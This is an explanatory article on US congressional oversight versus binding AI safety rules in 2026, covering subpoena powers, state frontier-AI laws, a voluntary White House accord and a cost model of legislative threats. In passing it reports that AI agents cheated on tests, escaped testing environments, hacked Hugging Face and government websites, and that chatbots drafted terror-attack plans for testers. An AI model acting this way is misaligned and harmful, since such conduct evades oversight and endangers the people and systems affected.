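# Congressional hearings as an alternative to new AI regulation, and the limited-government case against broader rules

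## Oversight, regulation and the steps between them

The United States Congress has two broad ways to deal with a company whose products worry its members. It can question the company, privately or publicly, or pass a law that tells the company what it must do. Questioning is part of oversight, which means finding out what a company or an agency has done and making someone answer for it. Regulation means control through rules with legal force. In the debate over artificial intelligence, some lawmakers and policy analysts hold that oversight is enough, at least for now, to keep frontier AI companies in check. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models.

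The dispute sharpened in the summer of 2026 after reports that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the incidents a warning shot. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said of the companies on 15 September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory safety standards that the government sets and enforces.

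### Committees and their hearings

The two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, divide their work among committees, groups of members who specialise in a subject such as banking or the armed services. Nearly every bill goes through a committee before the full chamber votes on it. A member of the majority party chairs each committee and largely decides which subjects get a hearing, when, and with which witnesses. The ranking member, the senior member from the other party, has far less control over the agenda. An election that changes the majority therefore changes who controls the hearings. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings and subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) for the chipmaker Nvidia alone.

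Responsibility for AI in Congress is spread across many committees. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten AI hearings across eight committees and subcommittees in about four months of 2023, and no committee dealt exclusively with technology. The staff who prepare the questions work for the chair or the ranking member, and few of them had scientific or technical training. The House science committee's staff shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. Lobbyists often suggest witnesses. Useful hearings are still possible, but anyone who wants hearings to take the place of rules is relying on committees with these limits.

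A hearing on a bill gathers information about a measure that the committee may later amend and send to the full chamber, and it can take place before anyone has written the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) reserves the term "oversight hearing" for sessions that review how the executive branch carries out policy. It calls a session on possible wrongdoing by a private firm an "investigative hearing". Investigative hearings are more often adversarial, and their witnesses more often testify under oath and under subpoena. In everyday political talk, people mostly ignore this distinction and say "oversight hearing" for any session that questions witnesses to find out what happened or how something works, rather than to consider a particular bill. The argument about AI companies follows that looser usage.

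The distinction between oversight and legislative hearings blurs in practice, because an inquiry into an accident may lead to a bill and a hearing on a bill may turn into an inquiry. According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee that holds hearings does not have to draft legislation from them or send a measure to the floor. A hearing can be the first step toward a law or a substitute for one, and a company called to testify often cannot know which it will be.

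### From a briefing to a licence

A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. A legislature can set one in a statute, or an agency can set one under powers granted by statute. American lawyers often use "regulation" only for agency rules, but in public debate the word covers both. Several weaker tools lie between a private conversation and a binding rule. The table is ordered from least to most compulsion.

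| Tool | What the company must do | Who uses it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Nothing; it chooses whether to send people | A committee or a single member | Goodwill, and perhaps a public hearing |
| Letter with questions | Nothing; it may answer some and skip others | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Voluntary testimony | Nothing until its witness speaks, and then tell the truth | A committee, usually through its chair | An empty seat on camera, or a subpoena |
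| Subpoenaed testimony | Appear and answer valid questions | A committee, under its chamber's rules | Possible prosecution for contempt of Congress |
| Disclosure law | Publish or report listed information | A legislature; an agency or attorney general enforces it | Usually a fine |
| Safety standard | Meet a level of safety that the government sets | A legislature, or an agency under a statute | Fines, or an order to stop |
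| Licensing | Get approval before developing or releasing a model | An agency under a statute | No lawful development or release |

One company can face several of these steps within days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, amid questions about whether Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. A House Intelligence briefing was due the following week, and Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for the company's board were likely. None of this required a new statute, but the steps in the bottom two rows would, and bills for both exist. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

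The ranking is less exact than the table suggests. A subpoena can have worse consequences for an individual than a typical disclosure law, since contempt of Congress (the offence of refusing a valid congressional demand for testimony or documents) can lead to jail. A disclosure law sits lower in the table because it has a wider reach. It binds every company in a class, year after year, whether or not anyone in Washington has noticed a problem, while a subpoena binds only the person or firm it names, for one inquiry, on matters a committee has already thought to ask about.

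A disclosure law is a binding rule, but it governs what a company tells people, while standards and licences govern what it may build or sell. Some people who say they oppose AI regulation mean only standards and licences, so they can consistently support a disclosure law.

### Three borderline cases

A law can require a company only to publish a safety framework, which describes the risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. The company, not the legislature, chooses the threshold and writes the rest of the framework. The duty to publish is still binding, because a company that publishes nothing breaks the law and is penalized.

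California's version, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, adds penalties to the publication requirement. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the state's attorney general can bring the case. The state can therefore enforce commitments that the company chose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, presents this arrangement as a deliberate bargain. Because the companies hold most of the expertise, they design the precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the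 claims.

The bargain has an obvious weakness, because a company that promises little has little to breach. The law does at least require the promises to address catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The fines are small compared with that damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, and that developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue need to file only a lighter report. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, the largest fine for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

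Self-policing means that companies set and enforce safety limits on themselves, alone or by agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, announced at the White House, under which the companies would adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no official announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to dates, including 31 December for hiring an auditor, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary. Breaking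 the accord carries no legal penalty.

The word "voluntary" could mislead, because a president has other ways to hurt a company. Two weeks before the signing, Trump posted that the government already held "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these firms. State law may also make a promise enforceable when federal law does not. If a company copied the accord's controls into the framework it publishes in California, the state's attorney general could presumably fine it for abandoning them.

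The hardest case is a committee chair telling a chief executive during a hearing to change course or face a new law. The law requires an invited witness only to answer truthfully, and a subpoenaed witness also to attend and answer questions. The chair's threat adds no legal duty, because a chair cannot enact a law without majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or the two-thirds votes needed to override a veto.

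So the expected penalty is roughly the chance that the law passes multiplied by what it would cost the company. In September 2026 that chance looked low. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told reporters that no AI proposal was close to a vote, and Roll Call described Trump as opposed to restrictions. A company might still give way to protect its reputation. Officials would then have used informal pressure, often known as jawboning, to get something that no legal order required. This pressure is strongest when a law has a real chance of passing, which is a problem for anyone who offers hearings as a reason never to pass one.

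### The law in December 2026

No comprehensive federal statute governs the safety of frontier AI. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. The strongest were still proposals in early December. Three states have passed frontier AI safety laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker. The governor of Illinois signed the third on 6 July. Dougherty (2026) described it in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* as modelled on the other two, and Edinger (2026) explained in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that it adds a yearly independent audit of safety practices. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to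 test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A wider, voluntary framework followed in August, under which the government can review frontier models. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials did not plan to publish the text. Older laws on fraud, computer crime, exports and liability for harm still apply to AI companies.

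Beier and MacCarthy (2026) dispute that the federal arrangement is "voluntary". In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, they call it a secretive, ad hoc licensing system and point to the administration's use of export controls as a "kill switch" on two Anthropic models. If they are right, the United States already has something like the last row of the table, but without the statute that would normally define it.

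### Who believes in limited government

Advocates of limited government hold that the state should keep to defined tasks, act within the law and step in only where private action fails. Beyond that, they divide roughly into three schools, though many writers belong to more than one.

Libertarians start from individual liberty and property. They generally prefer to rely on contracts, competition and lawsuits for actual harm rather than on rules written in advance. A strict libertarian may object even to a disclosure law, because it places a duty on a firm that has harmed nobody. Free-market conservatives are more likely to ask what a rule costs and whether it works, and some will accept one that costs little. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the usually pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster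 than detailed rules can. Civil libertarians worry most about speech, privacy and fair procedure. Many tolerate ordinary business regulation but distrust any official, including a committee chair, who can punish a company without giving reasons.

The schools also disagree about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A free-market conservative may want one national rule so that companies do not face fifty different state rules, while someone who sees the states as a check on Washington may think a single national rule would be worse.

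Party is a poor guide to where people stand on AI oversight. Among Republicans, Johnson would leave the companies to police themselves. Senator Thom Tillis wants the industry to write its own limits first, with consequences for firms that break them, and would put some of those limits into law. Senator Josh Hawley has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, signed the September letter for binding standards alongside Public Citizen, a consumer group not usually considered conservative.

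The demand that government act within the law can be an argument for a statute. Beier and MacCarthy want audits and licences, which most free-market writers would resist, but part of their case is that Congress should write the rules down so that the executive branch can no longer improvise them. A believer in limited government who fears official discretion more than compliance costs might accept audits and licences for that reason.

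## The argument for hearings in place of new rules

Several Republican leaders say Congress should keep studying AI companies and hold off on new binding rules. None of them appears to have made the whole case in one place, so the version below is pieced together from separate remarks. Some of the people whose remarks it uses would reject its conclusion.

1. Congress knows too little about frontier AI to write good rules for it.
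2. Testimony and public explanation can supply the missing knowledge.
3. Public exposure, with the threat of a law behind it, makes companies improve their safety measures.
4. Existing law already punishes most of the harms that AI might cause.
5. A mistaken rule costs more than a mistaken hearing and is harder to undo.

The conclusion is that Congress should question frontier AI companies in public and pass no new safety rules, at least for now. Premises 1 and 5 are reasons to avoid rules, and the other three are reasons to think the country can manage without them. Someone who accepted only premises 1 and 5 would have a case for doing nothing, not even holding hearings.

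Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. A researcher could in principle test what members of Congress know, what they learn from a hearing and whether companies behave differently afterwards. Premise 4 is partly a legal question about which laws cover which harms and partly an empirical question about whether anyone enforces them. Premise 5 mixes fact and value. Economists can estimate what a rule costs, but they cannot settle how long it is worth delaying a useful technology to avoid a small chance of disaster.

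### Who holds which premise

Speaker Johnson stated premise 1 in a television interview on 13 September 2026, when he called Congress "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier", as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. The next day he told reporters that Congress was not the expert because its members do not work in the companies' laboratories. He had also said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went further during the Biden administration. He said in a statement to a Senate hearing, which the voter-information group Vote Smart has republished, that Congress "understands so little about AI that it will do more harm than good".

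Congress's ignorance about AI is a reason to learn as well as to wait. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, and Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* for rebuilding that capacity. Premise 1 also depends on Congress working out the technical details itself, when it usually leaves them to an agency. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, which would have set the technical standards. Cruz blocked it, objecting that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). So ignorance in Congress does not rule out binding rules unless there is also a reason to distrust the agency that would write them, and limited-government writers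 have several such reasons.

Premise 2 has supporters with quite different aims. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill in September that would have made AI companies build a kill switch for rogue systems. He said afterwards that regulating something so pervasive would first require hearing from people in the industry (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that Congress has held dozens, perhaps hundreds, of AI hearings since 2023 (*Discussing AI Policy with House Rep. Begich*, 2026). He considers the slow pace partly "a feature, not a bug" and thinks the hearings have raised awareness and deepened the debate.

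Hearings can bring out facts. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said under oath that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He was describing where hardware had gone, and it is less clear that a chief executive could be as definite about how a new model will behave.

It is also odd to hold premises 1 and 2 together after three years of hearings. If testimony supplies the missing knowledge, Congress should know more by now, and the case for waiting should be weaker. House Speaker Mike Johnson's explanation is that the technology moves too fast. In remarks his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he said that a Senate group published 31 pages of principles in May 2024, that a House task force published its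 proposals that December after almost a year of work, and that much of this is now obsolete. He may be right, but the same speed would overtake whatever Congress learned from the next round of hearings, so his explanation counts against relying on testimony as well as against detailed statutes. An agency that can revise its standards would keep up more easily than hearings or detailed statutes.

Johnson came close to premise 3 in a CNBC interview on 29 September, hours before company leaders signed the White House accord. He hoped that safeguards would be voluntary. Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026) quotes him as saying of the companies, "I think they see the handwriting on the wall". He did not explain the phrase, and he could have meant a coming law or a public backlash. The difference matters a good deal in judging how much of the pressure on companies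 comes from Congress.

On premise 4, Johnson has said that "there are existing guardrails", though he added that Congress might need to do something. Cruz's examples were the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects the consumer information that credit agencies hold, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination. Neither has much bearing on an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that companies could be held liable in civil court for such cases under the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices and under state tort law, which lets injured people sue for wrongs such as negligence. Criminal hacking laws may fit less well because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with humans in mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability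 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also wants Congress to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on AI developers, so he evidently thinks existing law is useful but insufficient.

Premise 4 also depends on officials using the laws they have. In the same statement, Cruz praised existing law, called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority," and said that policing AI so aggressively would require new powers from Congress. One can believe both that old laws cover AI and that the commission overreached, but anyone who does has less existing law to rely on, since the commission is one of the enforcers Ohm had in mind.

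Cruz also supplied much of premise 5. He argued that the United States chose not to regulate the internet heavily in the 1990s and ended up with the world's most successful internet companies, so Congress should "pause before we regulate" AI. A mistaken rule is also harder to undo than a badly run hearing, which is over in a day. Repeal takes the same majorities as enactment, and by then an agency, and perhaps some companies, will have reasons to keep the rule. Supporters of binding rules reply that a mistaken rule should be compared with the absence of a rule that turns out to have been necessary. If an unregulated model contributed to mass deaths, Congress could not undo them. Legislators can also write an expiry date into a statute, which makes an error easier to correct.

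### Waiting for evidence, or preparing to legislate

People who support hearings may disagree about whether new rules should follow. In mid-September 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, issued a joint statement calling for public hearings with AI developers and other interested parties. Both senators sit on the Commerce Committee, which oversees AI safety standards. They wanted the hearings so that Congress could negotiate a framework for regulating AI development, according to Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026). Curtis wanted the United States to keep its competitive edge, but he also said that Congress must enact safeguards. These senators can accept that Congress needs to learn more (premise 1) and that hearings will help (premise 2), and conclude that Congress should hold the hearings soon and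 legislate afterwards.

House Democrats had made a similar request in August. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led a letter asking Johnson to arrange public hearings on a month of AI security incidents, with the chief executives testifying under oath. The signatories wanted to know what caused the incidents, whether the companies were negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

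Other members hold a position between preparing and waiting. In a statement published by House Science Committee Republicans, Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who led the committee in 2023, warned against rushing to regulate. He said he did not oppose all regulation but wanted any new requirements to be introduced methodically and openly. Cruz's position is less clear than his older statement suggests. When he blocked Warner's bill, he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", but he also said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Kight and colleagues, the bill would require frontier AI companies to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Frazier defends the slow pace but thinks Congress must at least specify which AI questions the federal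 government should settle.

One way to tell the two camps apart is to ask what a member would need to learn before voting for a rule. Paul wanted testimony and debate but did not say what would satisfy him. Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution", but he preferred that the companies take the lead in finding one. When reporters asked about the Curtis and Blunt Rochester proposal, Thune would not commit to a hearing or a bill. AI changes so quickly that there will always be more to learn, so a member who does not say how much knowledge is enough could wait indefinitely.

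Johnson has voiced most of the five premises but has put little emphasis on hearings. Casar's request depended on him and his committee chairs, and Stanciuc saw no sign that he would agree. Johnson instead pressed for a meeting of the president, members of Congress and company leaders, which took place behind closed doors on 29 September. A private meeting may inform the Speaker, but it exposes nothing to the public, so it cannot serve the purpose that premise 3 assigns to hearings.

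### Police patrols and fire alarms

Whether hearings can replace rules depends partly on how Congress learns of problems. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of activity on its own initiative to find violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot a problem, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do.

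McCubbins and Schwartz wanted to explain why Congress seemed to neglect oversight of federal agencies. They argued that it sensibly preferred "fire alarms", where members respond to complaints, to "police patrols", where members look for problems themselves. Members on patrol spend much of their time on conduct that troubles nobody, while alarms bring them grievances from voters, who may be grateful for help. The idea fits the argument for hearings fairly well, since a committee that waits for complaints does not need to understand everything an AI company does, as long as it can respond competently when someone reports a problem.

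Much of the congressional activity of 2026 began with an alarm. In July, AI agents broke out of their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 10 September, the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). The same week, safety warnings from Anthropic researchers led senators to call for AI rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

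In the autumn, government watchdogs did something closer to a patrol. They prompted the four most-used AI platforms to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced proposals. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is preparing hearings in response. But the test was possible because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are open to anybody, and investigators cannot send prompts to a model that exists only inside a company.

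An unreleased model has no customers to complain about it either, so only a few people could raise the alarm:

- Employees see the most, and the Anthropic researchers show that some will speak. They may be risking their careers, and confidentiality agreements may restrain others.
- Outside testers see a model if the company invites them, on terms that the company sets. The heads of two such groups, METR and Apollo Research, testified to the Senate on 30 September.
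- Government testers have access to some models before release, but under voluntary arrangements.
- Outside victims can complain, as Hugging Face could, but only once a model has already done damage beyond the company's walls.
- The company can report on itself. By October AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites.

Self-reporting has been valuable, and hearings could discourage it. If a chief executive who discloses an incident then faces a day of hostile questions on television, the next company has a reason to keep its incident quiet. Mandatory reporting would weaken this effect.

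McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that Congress would first set up the fire alarm, for instance by giving outsiders information and a right to complain. For unreleased models, that would probably mean a duty to report incidents or legal protection for employees who speak up. California requires incident reports, but they go to the state. Warner's bill would have required companies to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Patrols inside the companies would require even more legislation. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, recommended that the senators make evaluations mandatory during development and internal use. All of these measures are binding rules, so anyone who wants hearings to work as a fire alarm for unreleased models has good reason to support at least a reporting duty, which means giving up the claim that Congress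 needs no new rules.

### What the threat of a law is worth

Premise 3 rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company *c* and a new law would cost it *K*. Let p₀ be the chance that the law passes if the company does without the measure, and p₁ the chance if the company adopts it. Without the measure, the company faces an expected cost of p₀*K*. With the measure, it pays *c* for certain and still faces an expected cost of p₁*K*. A company that cares only about money will adopt the measure if

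*c* + p₁*K* < p₀*K*, which rearranges to *c* < (p₀ − p₁)*K*.

All the figures in the following table are invented, and *K* is $400 million throughout.

| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | Most the company would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law is a real prospect and the measure would help head it off | 0.40 | 0.10 | $120 million |
| A law is unlikely either way | 0.05 | 0.02 | $12 million |
| Congress will probably pass the law whatever the company does | 0.90 | 0.90 | $0 |
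| Congress will never pass the law | 0 | 0 | $0 |

In the first row the measure cuts the chance of a law by 0.30, which is worth 0.30 × $400 million, or $120 million. In the second it cuts the chance by 0.03, which is worth $12 million. A measure costing $50 million would go ahead in the first case but not in the second, although the model and its dangers are the same. Since p₁ cannot fall below zero, the company will never spend more than p₀*K*. With p₀ at 0.05, even a measure that removed all risk of a law would be worth only $20 million to it. In the third row, Congress has made up its mind to legislate, and it has no more leverage over the company's decision than if it had ruled out a law.

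Nobody knows p₀. Paul and Cruz each stopped a bill in September, but the sponsors had sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, so those defeats reveal little about how a majority would vote. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican behind the kill-switch bill, offered better evidence when he said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act. The November election has presumably raised the odds. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill from the new Congress would still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

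The formula overstates the effect of the threat in at least one respect, because it assumes that a single company's conduct changes the chance of a law passing. A law would cover the whole industry, and one careful company may make little difference to whether it passes. If a company acting alone lowered the chance of a law only from 0.40 to 0.37, the most it would spend would fall from $120 million to $12 million.

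The cost *K* also varies with the law and the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress in June to fund AI testing but not to require approval of models. By September, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard. A company may expect to gain from some rules, perhaps because they would burden its rivals more. *K* is then negative for that company, so threatening it with such a rule would achieve nothing.

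A more serious difficulty is that p₁ depends on what lawmakers believe about a measure. A new advisory board that an executive can describe at a hearing might lower the odds of a law as much as an expensive security upgrade that no outsider can inspect. If it does, the company has every reason to choose the board. The threat of a law thus buys whatever impresses Congress, and that will also be what makes models safer only if members and their staff can tell the difference. Premise 1 denies that they can, at least for now. (Whether real companies respond to threats of this kind is a separate question, on which other industries offer some evidence.)

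Companies have other reasons to be careful, which the formula can include as further terms:

*c* < (p₀ − p₁)*K* + *R* + (q₀ − q₁)*D*

Here *R* is the damage to the company's reputation that the measure would avoid, counted in lost customers, investors and staff. *D* is what a court would make the company pay for a serious accident under existing law, and q₀ and q₁ are the chances that it would have to pay without and with the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *R* is $15 million, *D* is $3 billion and the measure cuts the chance of paying from 2 percent to 1 percent. The liability term is then worth $30 million. Adding the $15 million for reputation and the $12 million from the weak threat in the table brings the total to $57 million, so the company would now adopt the $50 million measure.

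Hearings can increase *R* by making a failure widely known, and sworn testimony may help a later plaintiff. But both terms have limits. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to consider damage from a catastrophe beyond that amount. Concern for its reputation with investors may also encourage less caution. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for record-breaking stock-market listings would really restrain themselves when they could maximise the value of those listings.

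### Promising never to legislate

If congressional leaders promised never to pass a safety law, and companies believed them, p₀ and p₁ would both be zero. In the example above, reputation and liability would still give the company a $45 million incentive to act, but that falls just short of the measure's $50 million cost. Hearings might still embarrass companies into some improvements, but premise 3 would be weaker without the threat of legislation.

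Advocates of hearings can bring this about without promising anything. By arguing premises 1 and 5, they tell companies that Congress is not competent to write a rule and would probably regret one. An executive who hears leading members say this, and believes they mean it, will revise p₀ downward. An executive who read President Trump's post of 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president will do the same, since the president can veto a bill. Hearings therefore become less of a threat to companies as the case against rules becomes more persuasive.

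The best reply is that the argument only requires Congress not to legislate now, so Congress could still threaten to legislate next year if the companies fail. A threat that depends on the companies' conduct is stronger than a plan to legislate regardless. If Congress were certain to pass the law if companies refused a stated measure (p₀ = 1) and certain not to if they adopted it (p₁ = 0), the company in the example would spend up to the full $400 million. Leaders also can't make promises on behalf of a future Congress. Control of the committees changes in January 2027, and a serious accident could change many votes in a week. Schatz said in September that if an AI catastrophe occurred before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it.

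This reply works only for some people who make the argument. Someone who thinks any rule would do more harm than good cannot credibly threaten one, because they believe carrying out the threat would make things worse. Someone who thinks a rule is worse than good conduct by the companies but better than bad conduct can make the threat credibly. They also have to tell companies which measures would count and find a way to check whether companies have adopted them. Having a bill ready would help, and the one Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar are working on could serve. The White House accord is much vaguer. Its signatories wrote that it may make sense, over time, to turn the agreed steps into laws or regulations, without setting a deadline or specifying what failure would lead to a law.

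## What Congress can compel an AI company to do

AI companies give Congress most information voluntarily, because only a subpoena creates a legal duty to respond, according to *The Power to Investigate*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The two-week deadline that 29 House members gave OpenAI in August 2026 (reported by Stanciuc) therefore had no legal force.

### From an invitation to a subpoena

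Committees can question a company in more ways than individual members can. Their staff can request a transcribed interview, which is private and voluntary, or the chair can invite an executive to a public hearing. Many committees can also take a deposition, a private interview under oath in which lawyers for the majority and the minority question the witness with no member of Congress in the room. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists several requests that Nvidia faced in early December: a transcribed interview of Jensen Huang by three House committees on the 1st, an appearance by the company's general counsel on the 2nd and the Senate hearing on the 3rd.

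A subpoena legally requires the company to comply with the request, and the House and Senate have different rules for issuing one. In the House, most committee chairs can sign a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can act without the ranking member's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Chairs of other Senate committees need that consent or a committee vote. Each committee must also stay within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it, so a company can object if a committee with no responsibility for AI demands its safety records.

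A congressional subpoena can be broad. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a demand for all of an organisation's records on certain subjects, because the committee could not have known exactly what the organisation kept. That helps a committee investigating an AI company, since committee staff will rarely know which tests the company ran or what it called them.

Other government bodies can also compel answers. While members of Congress were writing letters about the summer's incidents, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. California's attorney general did the same to OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Both used powers they had under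 existing statutes.

### Who controls subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) put their Senate majority at 51 to 49 or better. A few hours later, ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) put the count at 53 to 43, with four seats undecided. Republicans will chair the committees and control their subpoenas until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

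If the Homeland Security Committee keeps its present rules, Maggie Hassan, who is already planning AI hearings, will have the unusual power to subpoena an AI company without any Republican's agreement. A Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee will need either the ranking member's agreement or the votes of the committee's Democrats, and a few absences or defections could defeat a vote.

AI investigations will also have to compete with other investigations for staff time. Robert Garcia, the California Democrat expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the election result with "LAWYER UP". But NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) lists the Jeffrey Epstein files and the president's business interests among the main targets.

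Republicans will then be unable to call a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Democrats were in 2026. But a minority can still force a vote on a subpoena. At a House Veterans' Affairs hearing on 2 September, Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, moved to subpoena two leaders of the software company Oracle, Larry Ellison and Mike Sicilia, over a health-records contract whose ceiling had risen from about $10 billion to $27 billion. *Subpoenas Served* (2026), a partisan account by the committee's Democrats, says Oracle had agreed to testify and then backed out. The Republican chair recessed the hearing and pressed Democrats to withdraw the motion, but the committee approved it 19 to 0 because Republicans did not want to vote against it in public. A motion to subpoena an AI company after an embarrassing incident might succeed for the same reason.

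The Congressional Research Service notes that members without a majority can also publish staff reports, hold unofficial hearings or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. A statute lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request records from federal agencies. They could use it to request Commerce Department records on its tests of AI models, but not to request records from the companies. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce such requests.

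### What the courts allow

The modern law of congressional investigations begins with *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). In 1924 Mally Daugherty, an Ohio banker, ignored subpoenas from a Senate committee that was investigating why his brother, the former attorney general, had failed to prosecute certain people. The Senate sent a deputy to take him into custody. The U.S. Supreme Court held that either chamber may compel a private individual to testify when it needs the testimony to legislate. The subject had to be one on which Congress could legislate, and the testimony had to help it do so, but no bill had to be pending. Frontier AI easily meets that test, since Congress can regulate interstate commerce.

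Thirty years later, John Watkins, a union organiser, refused to tell a House subcommittee which of his past associates had been Communists. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) because the subcommittee had not clearly explained to him how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court also wrote that Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure", and that an inquiry into someone's private affairs is invalid if it has no legislative purpose.

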